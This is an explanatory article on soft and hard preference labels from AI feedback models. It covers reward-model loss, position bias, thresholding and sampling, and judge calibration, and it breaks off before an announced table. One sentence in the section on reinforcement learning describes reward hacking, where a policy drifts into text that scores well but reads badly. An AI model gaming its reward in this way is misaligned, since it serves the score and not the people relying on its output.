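# Soft and hard preference labels from AI feedback models

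## What are soft and hard labels, and how does a feedback model produce them?

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Chatbot developers collect hundreds of thousands of these labels and use them to train language models to produce responses like the preferred ones. The labels first came from paid human annotators. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a second language model, called the feedback model, labeler or judge, compares the responses instead.

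A feedback model's judgement can enter the training data as a soft or hard label. A soft label is a probability, such as 0.62 that response A is better. A hard label is a 1 or a 0 and records only which response the model preferred.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced RLAIF as a way to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful text. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), from Google, compared RLAIF with training on human labels and described the labelling procedure in more detail. Human raters in that study found summaries from the two methods equally good.

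### From a prompt to a trained policy

Bai and colleagues start with a prompt, written by a crowdworker or a language model, that is meant to draw out a harmful answer. The assistant they want to improve writes two responses. The feedback model then gets the conversation, both responses and a principle, which is a sentence or two of plain English about what makes a response better. One of their sixteen principles is to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Another includes an instruction to avoid responses that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". They drew a principle at random for each comparison and report, as a qualitative impression without a figure, that this made the next stage more robust than using a single principle.

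The procedure yielded 182,831 labelled pairs. These covered harmlessness only. For helpfulness the team kept 135,296 comparisons by people, and mixed the two sets.

Labels on pairs do not go far by themselves, because the assistant keeps writing new responses during training that nobody has compared. Developers therefore fit a reward model to the labels: a network that reads a prompt and a single response and returns a score. (Anthropic's papers call it a preference model.) The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Users as Annotators* (2025) traces to a 1952 paper by the two statisticians of that name:

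P(A is better than B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ is the sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, called the reward margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 0.49 gives 0.62, and a margin of 3 gives 0.95. Conversely, a probability p corresponds to a margin of ln(p/(1−p)), the log-odds of p. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities are close to the labels.

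Reinforcement learning comes last. The assistant in training, now called the policy, writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses likelier. The reward model only approximates the feedback model's judgement, so a policy under this pressure can drift into text that scores well and reads badly, a failure known as reward hacking. The usual brake is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from its starting model:

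total reward = reward model's score − λ × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities over responses have moved from where they began, and λ is the penalty per unit of divergence. Its value varies considerably between papers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the earlier Anthropic paper whose settings Bai and colleagues reused, sets λ to 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the total penalty was usually less than 0.1, and the paper says it might be unnecessary. Lee and colleagues weight the score at 0.95 and the divergence at 0.05, which is equivalent to a λ of about 0.053, roughly fifty times larger. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, drops the KL term and reports no instability or over-optimization as a result.

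When developers keep a penalty, its effect depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, which depends on the labels. If more extreme labels lead the reward model to double the margins between its scores, a penalty with a fixed weight λ becomes half as strong relative to the reward.

### Reading a probability off the feedback model

Bai and colleagues put the comparison to the feedback model as a multiple-choice question. In outline the prompt looks like this:

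```
[introductory line]
[the conversation so far]
[one principle, phrased as a question or instruction]
Options:
(A) [first response]
(B) [second response]
The answer is:
```

A few worked examples in the same layout come before the question, and the prompt deliberately stops where the answer should begin. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so the feedback model doesn't have to write anything. We can look up the probabilities it gives to "(A)" and "(B)" as continuations. Lee and colleagues do the same with the tokens "1" and "2".

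Software usually reports these probabilities as logarithms. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the log-probability of "(A)" is −0.9 and that of "(B)" is −1.6. Exponentiating gives probabilities of 0.41 and 0.20. They do not add up to 1, because the model has spread the remaining 0.39 over other continuations, such as a line break or the start of a sentence. Normalizing means dividing each by the sum of the two:

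0.41 / (0.41 + 0.20) = 0.67

So the feedback model gives response A a probability of 0.67 and response B 0.33. Applying the sigmoid to the difference between the log-probabilities, σ(0.7), gives the same number, which means the label depends only on that difference. The drawback is that the label would still be 0.67 if the model had put 0.0041 on "(A)", 0.0020 on "(B)", and nearly everything else on a refusal to answer.

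Bai and colleagues used these normalized probabilities directly as training targets because they expected the probabilities to be fairly well calibrated. Labels of 0.7, for example, would be right about 70% of the time if they were well calibrated.

### Position bias and the second query

Language models often favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Lee and colleagues measured this position bias by showing a labeler each pair of summaries twice, swapping their order the second time, and counting how often it chose the same slot both times, and therefore a different summary. The largest of three versions of Google's PaLM 2 model did this on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. Random choices would do so on 50% of pairs, so the smallest model was less consistent than chance. When the largest model chose the same slot twice, it was the first slot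 94% of the time, while the two smaller models chose the second slot in 91% and 99% of such cases. Discounting one slot by a fixed amount would therefore not have corrected all three models.

In newer judges, position bias does not reliably shrink as models get larger, although those three figures suggest it would. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, ran the same swap test on four more recent judges. When the judges had to choose one of the two summaries, the rate ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters. These rates are probably due in good part to a harder test. The summaries were matched for length and most pairs were close to paraphrases of each other, whereas Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which human annotators had expressed a confident preference.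 Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when little else separates the candidates. In seven of their eight combinations of judge and prompt layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the source article, so moving the article could reverse the bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) also finds large differences between judges on the same summaries, from almost no bias in DeepSeek-V4-Flash to a strong bias towards the second slot in Claude-Haiku-4.5.

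Lee and colleagues correct for this by querying the labeler in both orders for every pair and averaging the two probabilities. In the example, response A got 0.67 in the first slot. Suppose it gets 0.57 in the second slot when the order is swapped. The average, 0.62, is the soft label that goes to the reward model. The gap between 0.67 and 0.57 comes from the slot, since the responses have not changed.

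Averaging hard verdicts over the two orders can lose a preference that soft verdicts would keep. Suppose the judge picks the response in the first slot both times. With hard verdicts, response A scores 1 in the first order and 0 in the second, for an average of 0.5. With soft verdicts, A might score 0.90 in the first slot and 0.30 in the second, for an average of 0.60, which still favours A. Averaged hard verdicts from two queries can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and a 0.5 of this kind is ambiguous, because the responses may be equally good or the judge may have based its choices on little besides the slot.

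Developers who use hard verdicts can handle a conflict in other ways. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, recommends recording it as a tie. The small study *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) discarded such pairs, keeping 307 of 382. Discarding gives cleaner labels, but it presumably removes close calls more often than easy ones, so the remaining data overstate the judge's confidence.

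### What thresholding discards

Thresholding turns a soft label into a hard one by giving 1 to whichever response is above 0.5. The label of 0.62 for response A becomes 1, as would a label of 0.51 or 0.99, so the soft label can't be recovered from the hard one.

If a hundred pairs all carry the label 0.62 and that number is accurate, response A is better in about 62 of them and response B in about 38. Soft labels preserve this split, but thresholding marks A as better in every pair, so about 38 of the labels are wrong and indistinguishable from the correct ones. If the feedback model's probabilities are badly off, the soft labels give a wrong frequency instead, and thresholding discards less useful information.

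Lee and colleagues train the reward model on soft labels but use hard labels to check the labeler against people. For this check, they threshold the labeler's output, so that 0.6 against 0.4 becomes 1 against 0, and count how often the winner matches the human choice. On summaries, agreement was 78.0% for the largest PaLM 2 and 62.7% for the smallest. This score does not measure confidence. A labeler that gave every winner 0.51 would score the same as one that gave every winner 0.99 if they picked the same winners, though the two would produce very different training data for a reward model. Agreement with people, the figure most often quoted for AI judges, therefore cannot show whether the probabilities are worth keeping.

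### How recent pipelines record judgements

Reading a soft label off the answer tokens requires the model's token probabilities, which commercial interfaces do not always provide. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark that relies on judges' token probabilities, had to exclude several commercial models for this reason. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists two alternatives. A developer can repeat the query and average the binary verdicts, or prompt the judge to state a number. Ten queries that split six to four give a label of 0.6, but they cost ten times as much as one query. Many judges now write out their reasoning before the verdict, which tends to push the answer probabilities close to 0 or 1.

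Recent reports on open models mostly describe ratings. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss model family, a judge rates each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. For each aspect, the developers average the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities, rather than taking the most likely one. If the judge gives a 4 a probability of 60% and a 5 a probability of 40%, the result is 4.4. They then average the results over the four aspects. Lee and colleagues had already used a similar weighted rating, on a scale from 1 to 10, directly as the reward in a variant of their method that needs no reward model.

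Apertus 1.5 then uses these finely graded scores to pick the best and the worst response to each prompt, which it marks "chosen" and "rejected". This is the format for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model. The pair is a hard label, so a gap of 0.3 points and a gap of 3 points look the same in the data set, although picking the two extremes makes small gaps rarer. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same reduction from scores to pairs for a Japanese model family, but with some pairs first filtered by the size of the gap. For safety data, the two scores must differ by at least one point.

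Other pipelines use the judge's scores directly in reinforcement learning. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the judge compares two responses, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, plus a ranking from 1 to 6 that breaks ties. The policy generates sixteen responses to each prompt. Each response appears in two comparisons, once first and once second, and its reward is based on the average of its two scores. Olmo 3 uses a judge's score between 0 and 1 as the reward for general chat.

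In Nemotron 3 Nano and Olmo 3, the judge's degree of preference is reflected in the size of a reward. In Apertus 1.5 and LLM-jp-4, it helps to select the pairs but is not included in the label. Unlike the two founding papers, none of these four recipes gives a reward model a pairwise probability like 0.62.

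## What does each kind of label teach the reward model?

A soft label sets a specific margin between the reward scores of the two responses in a pair, while a hard label pushes the winner's score above the loser's without setting how far. This difference comes from the loss, the number that training minimizes.

### The best margin for each label

Write d for the reward margin r(A) − r(B), and p for the label, the target probability that response A is better. The usual loss is the cross-entropy between the label and the reward model's own probability, σ(d):

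L(d) = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d))

When the hard label is 1, the second term is zero and the loss is −ln σ(d). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives this standard loss for pairs with a winner and a loser.

Training follows the slope of this loss. The derivative of ln σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), and that of ln(1 − σ(d)) is −σ(d), so

dL/dd = −p(1 − σ(d)) + (1 − p)σ(d) = σ(d) − p

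The slope is the reward model's probability minus the label. If the label is 0.62 and the reward model gives A a probability of 0.5, the slope is −0.12 and the update widens the margin. If the reward model gives A 0.95 instead, the slope is +0.33 and the update narrows the margin. The slope is zero only where σ(d) = p, or d = ln(p/(1−p)), the log-odds of the label. Because the slope increases with d, this is the only minimum.

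| Label for A | Best margin | Loss at that margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.06 |
| 1 (hard) | none; larger is always better | approaches 0 |

Small errors in a label matter most near 0 and 1, where the same change in probability changes the best margin more. Raising a label from 0.60 to 0.62 adds 0.08 to the best margin, while raising it from 0.97 to 0.99 adds 1.12. Clamping labels to between 0.4 and 0.6 would cap the best margin for any pair at 0.41.

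The last column shows why training losses on soft and hard labels are not comparable. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the loss on a soft label equals the KL divergence between the label and the model's probability, plus a constant that depends only on the label. A reward model that fits a label of 0.62 perfectly still has a loss of 0.66, only slightly below the 0.69 of a model that scores both responses equally.

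For a hard label of 1, the slope is σ(d) − 1. It rises toward zero as the margin grows, from −0.38 at a margin of 0.49 to −0.01 at 4.6, but never reaches it. A single pair with a hard label therefore has no finite best margin.

With either kind of label, the margin encodes how reliably A wins, which can differ from how much better A is. If two responses are identical except for one spelling mistake, nearly every judge will pick the clean one. The label might be 0.99 and the margin 4.6, though few readers would care about the difference. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, found a related mismatch in a robot simulation. A model that learned from truthful comparisons ended up tracking how often an outcome won comparisons rather than how often it occurred.

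### What keeps hard-label margins finite

Conflicting labels are part of the reason that reward models trained on hard labels produce finite scores. Suppose a data set has 100 similar pairs, and A wins in 62 of them and B in 38. If the reward model can't tell these pairs apart, it has to give them all the same margin. The 62 wins push the margin up and the 38 losses push it down, until it settles at 0.49. Hard labels can therefore teach the same margin as soft labels of 0.62 if 62% of them favor A.

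A network with enough capacity can escape this balance by memorizing each pair's label. Developers commonly counter this with regularization or early stopping. Regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, discourages extreme scores. Early stopping ends training before the margins have grown very far, and it works because the push from a hard label weakens as the margin grows. If a margin moved at a speed equal to the slope, it would take about twelve times as long to reach 4.6 as to reach 2. The scale of a hard-label reward model's scores therefore depends partly on when its developers stopped training.

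Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained a Llama-2-7B reward model on Anthropic's human comparisons with the usual hard labels. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose until about step 4,500, then fell significantly as training continued, even on pairs that GPT-4 had relabelled. They attribute the fall to the model fitting wrong labels, which are common in this kind of data. As evidence, they cite agreement rates between crowdworkers of only 60% to 70%.

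Wang and colleagues then made soft labels from the same data by training ten reward models on it in different random orders, averaging the ten margins for each pair, and applying the sigmoid. A reward model trained on these labels kept its accuracy to the end of training. But for about a quarter of the pairs, the average margin favored the response that humans had rejected, so the soft labels also changed many winners. Training was also stable in a variant that kept hard labels but reversed the 10% of pairs with the lowest average margins. Correcting wrong winners may therefore account for most of the stability, with softness adding little. Another variant kept every original winner and required larger margins for clearer pairs. The reward model's accuracy still fell late in training, though by less than with plain hard labels.

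### Thresholded and sampled hard labels

Developers can turn a probability into a hard label by thresholding it or by sampling from it, and the results differ considerably. Suppose the feedback model gives A a 0.62 probability of being better in each of a hundred similar pairs. Thresholding labels A the winner every time, so there are no losses to keep the reward margin at 0.49, the value that corresponds to 0.62. More data does not reduce this bias in the target, because another thousand such pairs would add a thousand more wins for A.

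Sampling draws each label at random, giving A the win with probability 0.62. That yields about 62 wins and 38 losses, and the average slope is

0.62 (σ(d) − 1) + 0.38 σ(d) = σ(d) − 0.62

This is the slope for a soft label of 0.62, so sampled and soft labels train the reward model towards the same margin on average.

An AI judge's hard labels are thresholded if the developer always takes the judge's more likely answer, and sampled if the developer draws the answer at random from the judge's probabilities. Human labels look more like samples, because different annotators would often choose differently on the same pair. A developer who replaces human annotators with a thresholded judge therefore loses the disagreement that kept the reward model's margins moderate, even if the judge picks winners as well as the annotators did.

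Sampling hard labels adds noise, especially on close calls. A label that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has variance p(1−p), which is 0.24 at p = 0.62 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99. Over a hundred similar pairs with p = 0.62, the share of wins would typically fall between 0.57 and 0.67, which corresponds to a best-fitting reward margin between 0.28 and 0.71. With ten thousand pairs, the range for the share of wins narrows to roughly 0.615 to 0.625. Soft labels have none of this noise because every pair is labeled 0.62.

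In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove this equivalence for any number of classes and test it on image classification. They used 10,000 small photographs for which earlier researchers had recorded the distribution of people's answers. They trained the same network on soft labels, on majority votes (the equivalent of thresholding), and on labels sampled afresh at each pass through the data, then scored each network by its cross-entropy against the human answers, where lower is better. Soft labels scored 0.510 and sampled labels 0.505, a difference well within chance. Majority votes scored 0.728, so thresholding made the network's probabilities much worse. It lowered accuracy by only about one point, to 85.7%, compared with 86.9% for soft labels and 87.0% for sampled labels.

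When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept the same sampled label for 5, 10 or 50 passes in a row instead of sampling afresh, the score worsened from 0.503 to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669. A network trained repeatedly on one random label can memorize it as if it were certain. A preference data set with one stored label per pair carries this risk, although reward models usually train for far fewer passes than the 200 in this experiment.

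Sampled labels sometimes did better than soft labels despite their extra variance. When each photograph's soft label came from only five votes, sampled labels scored 0.560 against 0.586 for soft labels (lower is better), and the advantage stayed about the same size with up to fifty votes. Each comparison used five training runs, so the evidence is only suggestive. One plausible reason is that a share computed from five votes is a rough estimate, and the sampling noise keeps the network from fitting it too exactly. The same could happen with preference labels that come from querying a judge five or ten times.

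### Reward models trained on graded labels

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) extends the variance argument to ordinal feedback, its term for labels with several grades of preference, such as 0, 0.5 and 1. It also tests the argument on reward models.

The paper's theory rests on one assumption, that the label for each pair averages out to the true preference probability, meaning the share of the population that prefers A. Individual labels may be far off if their errors cancel. The paper compares this to a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. If the true probability is 0.8 and the grades are 0, 0.5 and 1, a label that is 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the other 40% meets the assumption. A thresholded label doesn't, because it would be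 1 every time and so average 1 instead of 0.8.

Under this assumption, every grading system gives any reward model the same expected loss, so with unlimited data, training on any of them would produce the same scores. With limited data, finer grades lower the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available reward models could fit random noise. The proof relies on the loss being linear in the label, which means that replacing a random label with its average can only reduce the best possible fit to noise. Lower Rademacher complexity reduces the upper limit on how much worse a model can do on new pairs from the same source than on its training pairs, but the theorem does not guarantee higher accuracy.

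Liu and colleagues took a public set of 77,016 preference pairs that had only hard labels and created soft labels with a 27-billion-parameter reward model already trained on the same pairs. The model's raw probabilities were bunched close to 1, so the team divided its margins by 20/3. This moved the peak to between 0.6 and 0.7, nearer to the weak preferences common in two other data sets. They also sampled three labels from each soft label, with five, three and two grades. They then trained small reward models on each version, five times each, and tested them on 1,024 held-out pairs and on RewardBench, a benchmark from other sources.

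| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B, held-out pairs | Llama 3.2 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2 2B, held-out pairs | Gemma 2 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Five grades | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Three grades | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Sampled 0 or 1 | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |

Soft labels beat sampled hard labels by about five points on RewardBench for both models, several times the spread between training runs. On held-out pairs from the same source, the gap was half a point or less and within the usual variation. The theorem concerns pairs from the same source, so it does not cover the large gain on RewardBench.

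The ordering fits the variance argument. For a soft label of 0.65, the variance of the sampled label is 0.02 with five grades, 0.05 with three and 0.23 with two, and RewardBench accuracy drops most sharply between three grades and two. That is also the step at which labels can start to reverse the original winner. The 27-billion-parameter model gave every original winner a probability of at least 0.5. A label of 0.65 becomes 0.5 or 0.8 under five grades and 0.5 or 1 under three, so it never favors the original loser. Under two grades, it becomes 0 in 35% of cases and does favor the original loser.

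The first experiment doesn't compare soft labels with thresholded ones, so it doesn't show which work better. It shows that soft labels beat hard labels sampled from them, and that sampling adds noise by reversing some of the data set's original labels. Thresholding would have recovered the original labels with no reversals. Liu and colleagues also chose the learning rate and other settings by how well they worked with soft labels, which may have favoured soft labels somewhat.

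Another test, using hinge loss, helps separate the effect of lower variance from that of graded margins. Hinge loss penalizes a pair only until its margin reaches a fixed value, which Liu and colleagues set to 2. Under their version of this loss, the best margin is 2 for every label above 0.5, whether it is 0.62 or 0.99. Soft labels still did better than sampled ones on RewardBench, with 78.0% against 75.8% for the Llama model. Graded target margins can't explain that gain, so lower variance probably does. The gap was smaller than under cross-entropy, which might mean that graded margins add something there, but the two losses also differ in other ways.

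The second experiment comes closer to testing thresholded labels. Liu and colleagues fixed the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share labeled 0.5, which they call ties. By the sampling rule they describe, all the other pairs keep the original winner. The Gemma model reached 93.6% accuracy on held-out pairs without ties, and 94.7% to 95.3% with 25% to 75% ties. Its held-out loss changed far more, falling from 6.48 to about 0.6. We would expect good accuracy with a very high loss, as in the run without ties, from a model whose margins have grown much too large. On RewardBench the benefit was inconsistent. The best share of ties was 25% for Gemma and 75% for Llama, and each model did worse than its no-ties version at some other share. Training on ties alone failed, with a loss of 0.693, or ln 2, the loss of a model that gives every response the same score.

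### When thresholded labels give a better ranking

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, compare soft labels with thresholded ones, but don't train a reward model. They asked eight open language models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to compare summaries of 100 news articles, with 16 summaries per article. Each model judged every pair in both orders. The researchers averaged the results from the two orders, then fitted a Bradley–Terry score to each summary, once from the probabilities and once from thresholded versions of them. They measured how well the rankings from each fit correlated with human ratings.

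Thresholded labels gave the better overall ranking for six of the eight judges. The differences were often small, but the correlation (on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement) was 36.1 with thresholded labels and 33.2 with soft labels for DeepSeek-LLM-7B, and 44.6 and 42.4 for Qwen2.5-7B. Soft labels did slightly better for Gemma-2-9B, the strongest judge, at 50.4 against 50.0. With all eight judges combined, soft labels were clearly better, at 49.4 against 47.3.

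The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score, so the margins between responses must add up. If a judge gives A over B a probability of 0.62 and B over C the same, the two margins of 0.49 add to 0.98, and the probability of A over C has to be 0.73. If all of a judge's probabilities fit together in this way, soft and thresholded labels recover the same ranking. Real judges aren't this consistent, and might give A over C 0.95 or even prefer C to A. A reward model trained on soft labels has to reconcile these conflicting margins, and one greatly overstated probability can shift several scores. Thresholding keeps only which response the judge preferred, which may be more reliable than the size of the preference.

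Judges with more circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) generally gained more from thresholding, although Mistral-7B was an exception on one of the four rating criteria. Pooling judges probably helped the soft labels because the judges' individual errors partly cancelled out. On a second data set, of chatbot replies, pooled soft labels again did better overall but did worse on engagingness, where the judges' preferences remained very inconsistent.

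A trained reward model has the same constraint because it also gives each response one score. Unlike these fits, it has to predict scores for responses that nobody has compared. Qian and colleagues also measured only the order of the summaries. Their result is good evidence that thresholding can improve a ranking when a judge's probabilities are erratic, but it doesn't show whether the distances between the scores improve.

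### Soft labels for individual reasoning steps

More recent tests come from process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a mathematics problem. To label a step, researchers have a language model finish the solution several times from that point. The soft label is the share of attempts that reach the correct answer, while the hard label is usually 1 if any attempt does.

Studies disagree on whether soft or hard labels work better. *MM-PRM* (2025) used its reward model to pick the best of sixteen solutions to school mathematics problems with images. Soft labels led to higher accuracy under all six ways of combining the step scores. With a simple average, accuracy was 43.0% for soft labels and 34.4% for hard labels, but the gap shrank to 37.4% and 36.8% when only the lowest step score was used. In *SCOPE* (2025), hard labels did better by 0.3% on a similar selection test and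 by 1.6% on a test of finding errors. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found little difference at first. After they removed about half their data, keeping solutions where a language-model judge agreed about the location of the error, hard labels did substantially better.

Zhang and colleagues used squared error for soft labels and cross-entropy for hard ones, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of label type. Their explanation still seems persuasive. A step is either correct or incorrect, but the soft label measures how often a model succeeds afterwards. A correct step in a very hard problem might lead to the right answer in only two of eight attempts and get a soft label of 0.25. Its hard label would be 1, because the cut-off is zero and any score above it counts as correct. Performance fell when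 they raised the cut-off.

So in these tests, the hard label is sometimes closer than the soft label to what the reward model should learn. The same problem could arise with preferences. A soft label of 0.62 might approximate the share of people who would prefer response A, which is a sensible target for a reward margin. It might instead reflect the feedback model's difficulty with a question that has a definite answer, such as which of two proofs is valid. In that case, the soft label trains the reward model to reproduce the feedback model's uncertainty, even when a few careful checks would have found the answer.

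Comparisons of ordinary reward models often change even more variables at once. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared regression on graded scores with Bradley–Terry training on binary preferences, using the same underlying responses. Regression performed much better, though the gap was much smaller for stronger base models. The two approaches also differed in loss, annotation style and treatment of ties, so the softness of the labels may have had little effect on the result.

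### The feedback model as a teacher

In knowledge distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher model, which is often larger. A reward model trained on a feedback model's soft labels is a student in this sense. However, much of the appeal of distillation comes from tasks with many classes, where the teacher's probabilities can show, for example, that a dog in a photograph looks a bit like a wolf and nothing like a lorry. A preference label has only two options, so a soft label can add only the degree of preference.

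Liu and colleagues' theory splits the effect of distillation into bias and variance. Variance is lower when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities than when it learns from labels sampled from them, because the student has less random noise to fit. The bias comes from the teacher's mistakes, which become part of the student's target. Liu and colleagues also show that a teacher's soft labels have lower variance than the original data, but for this they assume that the teacher's errors average out to zero over many retrainings.

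A feedback model's errors may well not average out. If it favours long responses, it will err in the same direction on thousands of pairs, and the reward model will learn that preference as readily as any other. Sampling labels from the feedback model's probabilities would pass on the same error. Liu and colleagues' experiment used an unusually good feedback model, which ranked first on RewardBench at the time. Part of the reward models' five-point gain on that benchmark may come from copying its judgement more exactly, and that part would have been smaller with a worse feedback model.

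Errors in the strength of a preference and errors in its direction affect soft and hard labels differently. Suppose people prefer response A in 62% of cases but the feedback model gives 0.90. The soft label then trains the reward model toward a margin of 2.20 instead of the correct 0.49. The thresholded label is 1 whether the feedback model gives 0.62 or 0.90, so this error doesn't change it, but 1 is even further from 0.62 than 0.90 is. If the feedback model gives 0.45 instead, it prefers the wrong response. The soft label then does limited harm, because its best margin is only −0.20, while the thresholded label pushes B's score above A's without limit.

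More data reduces variance but not bias, so which source of labels is better can depend on the number of labels. Suppose the feedback model gives A a 0.70 probability of being preferred on pairs where 62% of people prefer A. Its error is 0.08 however many pairs it labels. If people give hard labels to n similar pairs, the share that favor A has a typical error of 0.485/√n, which falls below 0.08 at about 37 pairs. With more pairs than that, the noisy human labels give the reward model a better target than the feedback model's consistent but slightly biased labels.

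## Are a feedback model's probabilities well calibrated?

The case for soft labels relied on a 2022 finding that pretrained models gave well-calibrated answers to multiple-choice questions. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning usually make a model overconfident, and most of the recent measurements of AI judges show probabilities that are too extreme. Simple corrections remove part of the error, but they need some trusted labels.

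### How to measure calibration

To check calibration, we need pairs with a trusted answer. We group the labels by stated probability and compare each group's average with how often the favored response really was better. Here is an invented example with 200 pairs, where each label is the probability of the response that the feedback model favors:

| Stated probability | Pairs | Average stated | Share correct | Gap |
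|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 40 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

A reliability plot shows the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs:

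0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.09

The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the favored response was better and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If every label in the example equals its group's average, the score is 0.21. Correcting the labels to 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80 would lower it only to 0.20, because most of the score comes from how hard it is to predict which response in each pair is better.

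A low ECE doesn't make labels useful. If the order of the responses is random, a judge that always answers 0.5 has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25, but its labels don't show which response is better. Thresholding keeps the judge's choice of winner but makes the labels overconfident. The example judge picks the right winner in 141 of 200 pairs, so its hard labels assign a probability of 1 to choices that are correct 70.5% of the time. Their ECE and Brier score are both 0.295.

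Expected calibration error (ECE) does not show where on the probability scale the errors fall, although errors near 0 and 1 distort a reward model's margins most. Researchers also group the labels in different ways, so ECE figures are best compared within a study.

### What should the labels match?

A label of 0.7 can represent the feedback model's uncertainty about a question with one correct answer, or its estimate of the share of people who prefer response A.

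*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the second target, defining the correct probability as the chance that a randomly chosen annotator from some population would prefer the response. Labels from single, randomly chosen annotators can test a judge against this target because, on average, they match the split in that population.

Majority votes can't show whether a judge's probabilities match the split among people. If 70% of people prefer A in every pair, the majority always favors A, so a judge that correctly reports 0.70 looks underconfident by 0.30. Tuning a judge to match majority votes would make its labels more extreme than the split among people justifies.

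Most published tests use questions with one correct answer. They measure whether a judge's confidence tracks its accuracy. This is related to whether its probabilities match the share of people who prefer each response, but it isn't the same.

### The evidence from 2022

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four of Anthropic's pretrained models, ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They used lettered multiple-choice questions in nearly the same layout as the Constitutional AI prompt and measured the probability each model assigned to each answer letter. The largest model was well calibrated on a broad collection of tasks, including exam questions, logic puzzles and questions built around common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included worked examples. Across the tasks in one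 large benchmark, calibration did not noticeably correlate with accuracy.

Calibration depended on the question format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell significantly, and twenty worked examples didn't fix this. Their explanation is that a model given concrete options only has to weigh them against each other. A preference comparison offers two concrete options, so it should be one of the easier cases. On true-or-false questions, the largest model was again well calibrated, except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

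Bai and colleagues published a reliability plot for the labels of their 52-billion-parameter feedback model on comparisons that test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and called its probabilities "reasonably well-calibrated". They suspected that this calibration was why soft labels worked better than hard ones in their experiments.

The plot is encouraging but limited evidence. The full evaluation has 438 pairs, or about 44 per group if divided evenly into ten, and chance alone could easily move a group's share correct by seven percentage points. The researchers wrote the conversations and ranked the responses themselves, so the plot measures agreement with their judgement rather than with how opinion splits in a wider population. The training pairs also differed from the evaluation pairs, since each consisted of two responses from the same assistant to a provocative prompt, and they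 may have included more close calls.

The feedback model that produced these soft labels was a pretrained model without instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Few developers would use such a model as a judge today.

### What post-training does

Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at an assistant trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and its calibration appeared very poor. This did not surprise them, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward.

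*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the change in six newer open models. Each model answered four-option exam questions in three settings: the pretrained version with a plain prompt, the instruction-tuned version with the same prompt, and the instruction-tuned version with its usual chat formatting. The table gives the ECE.

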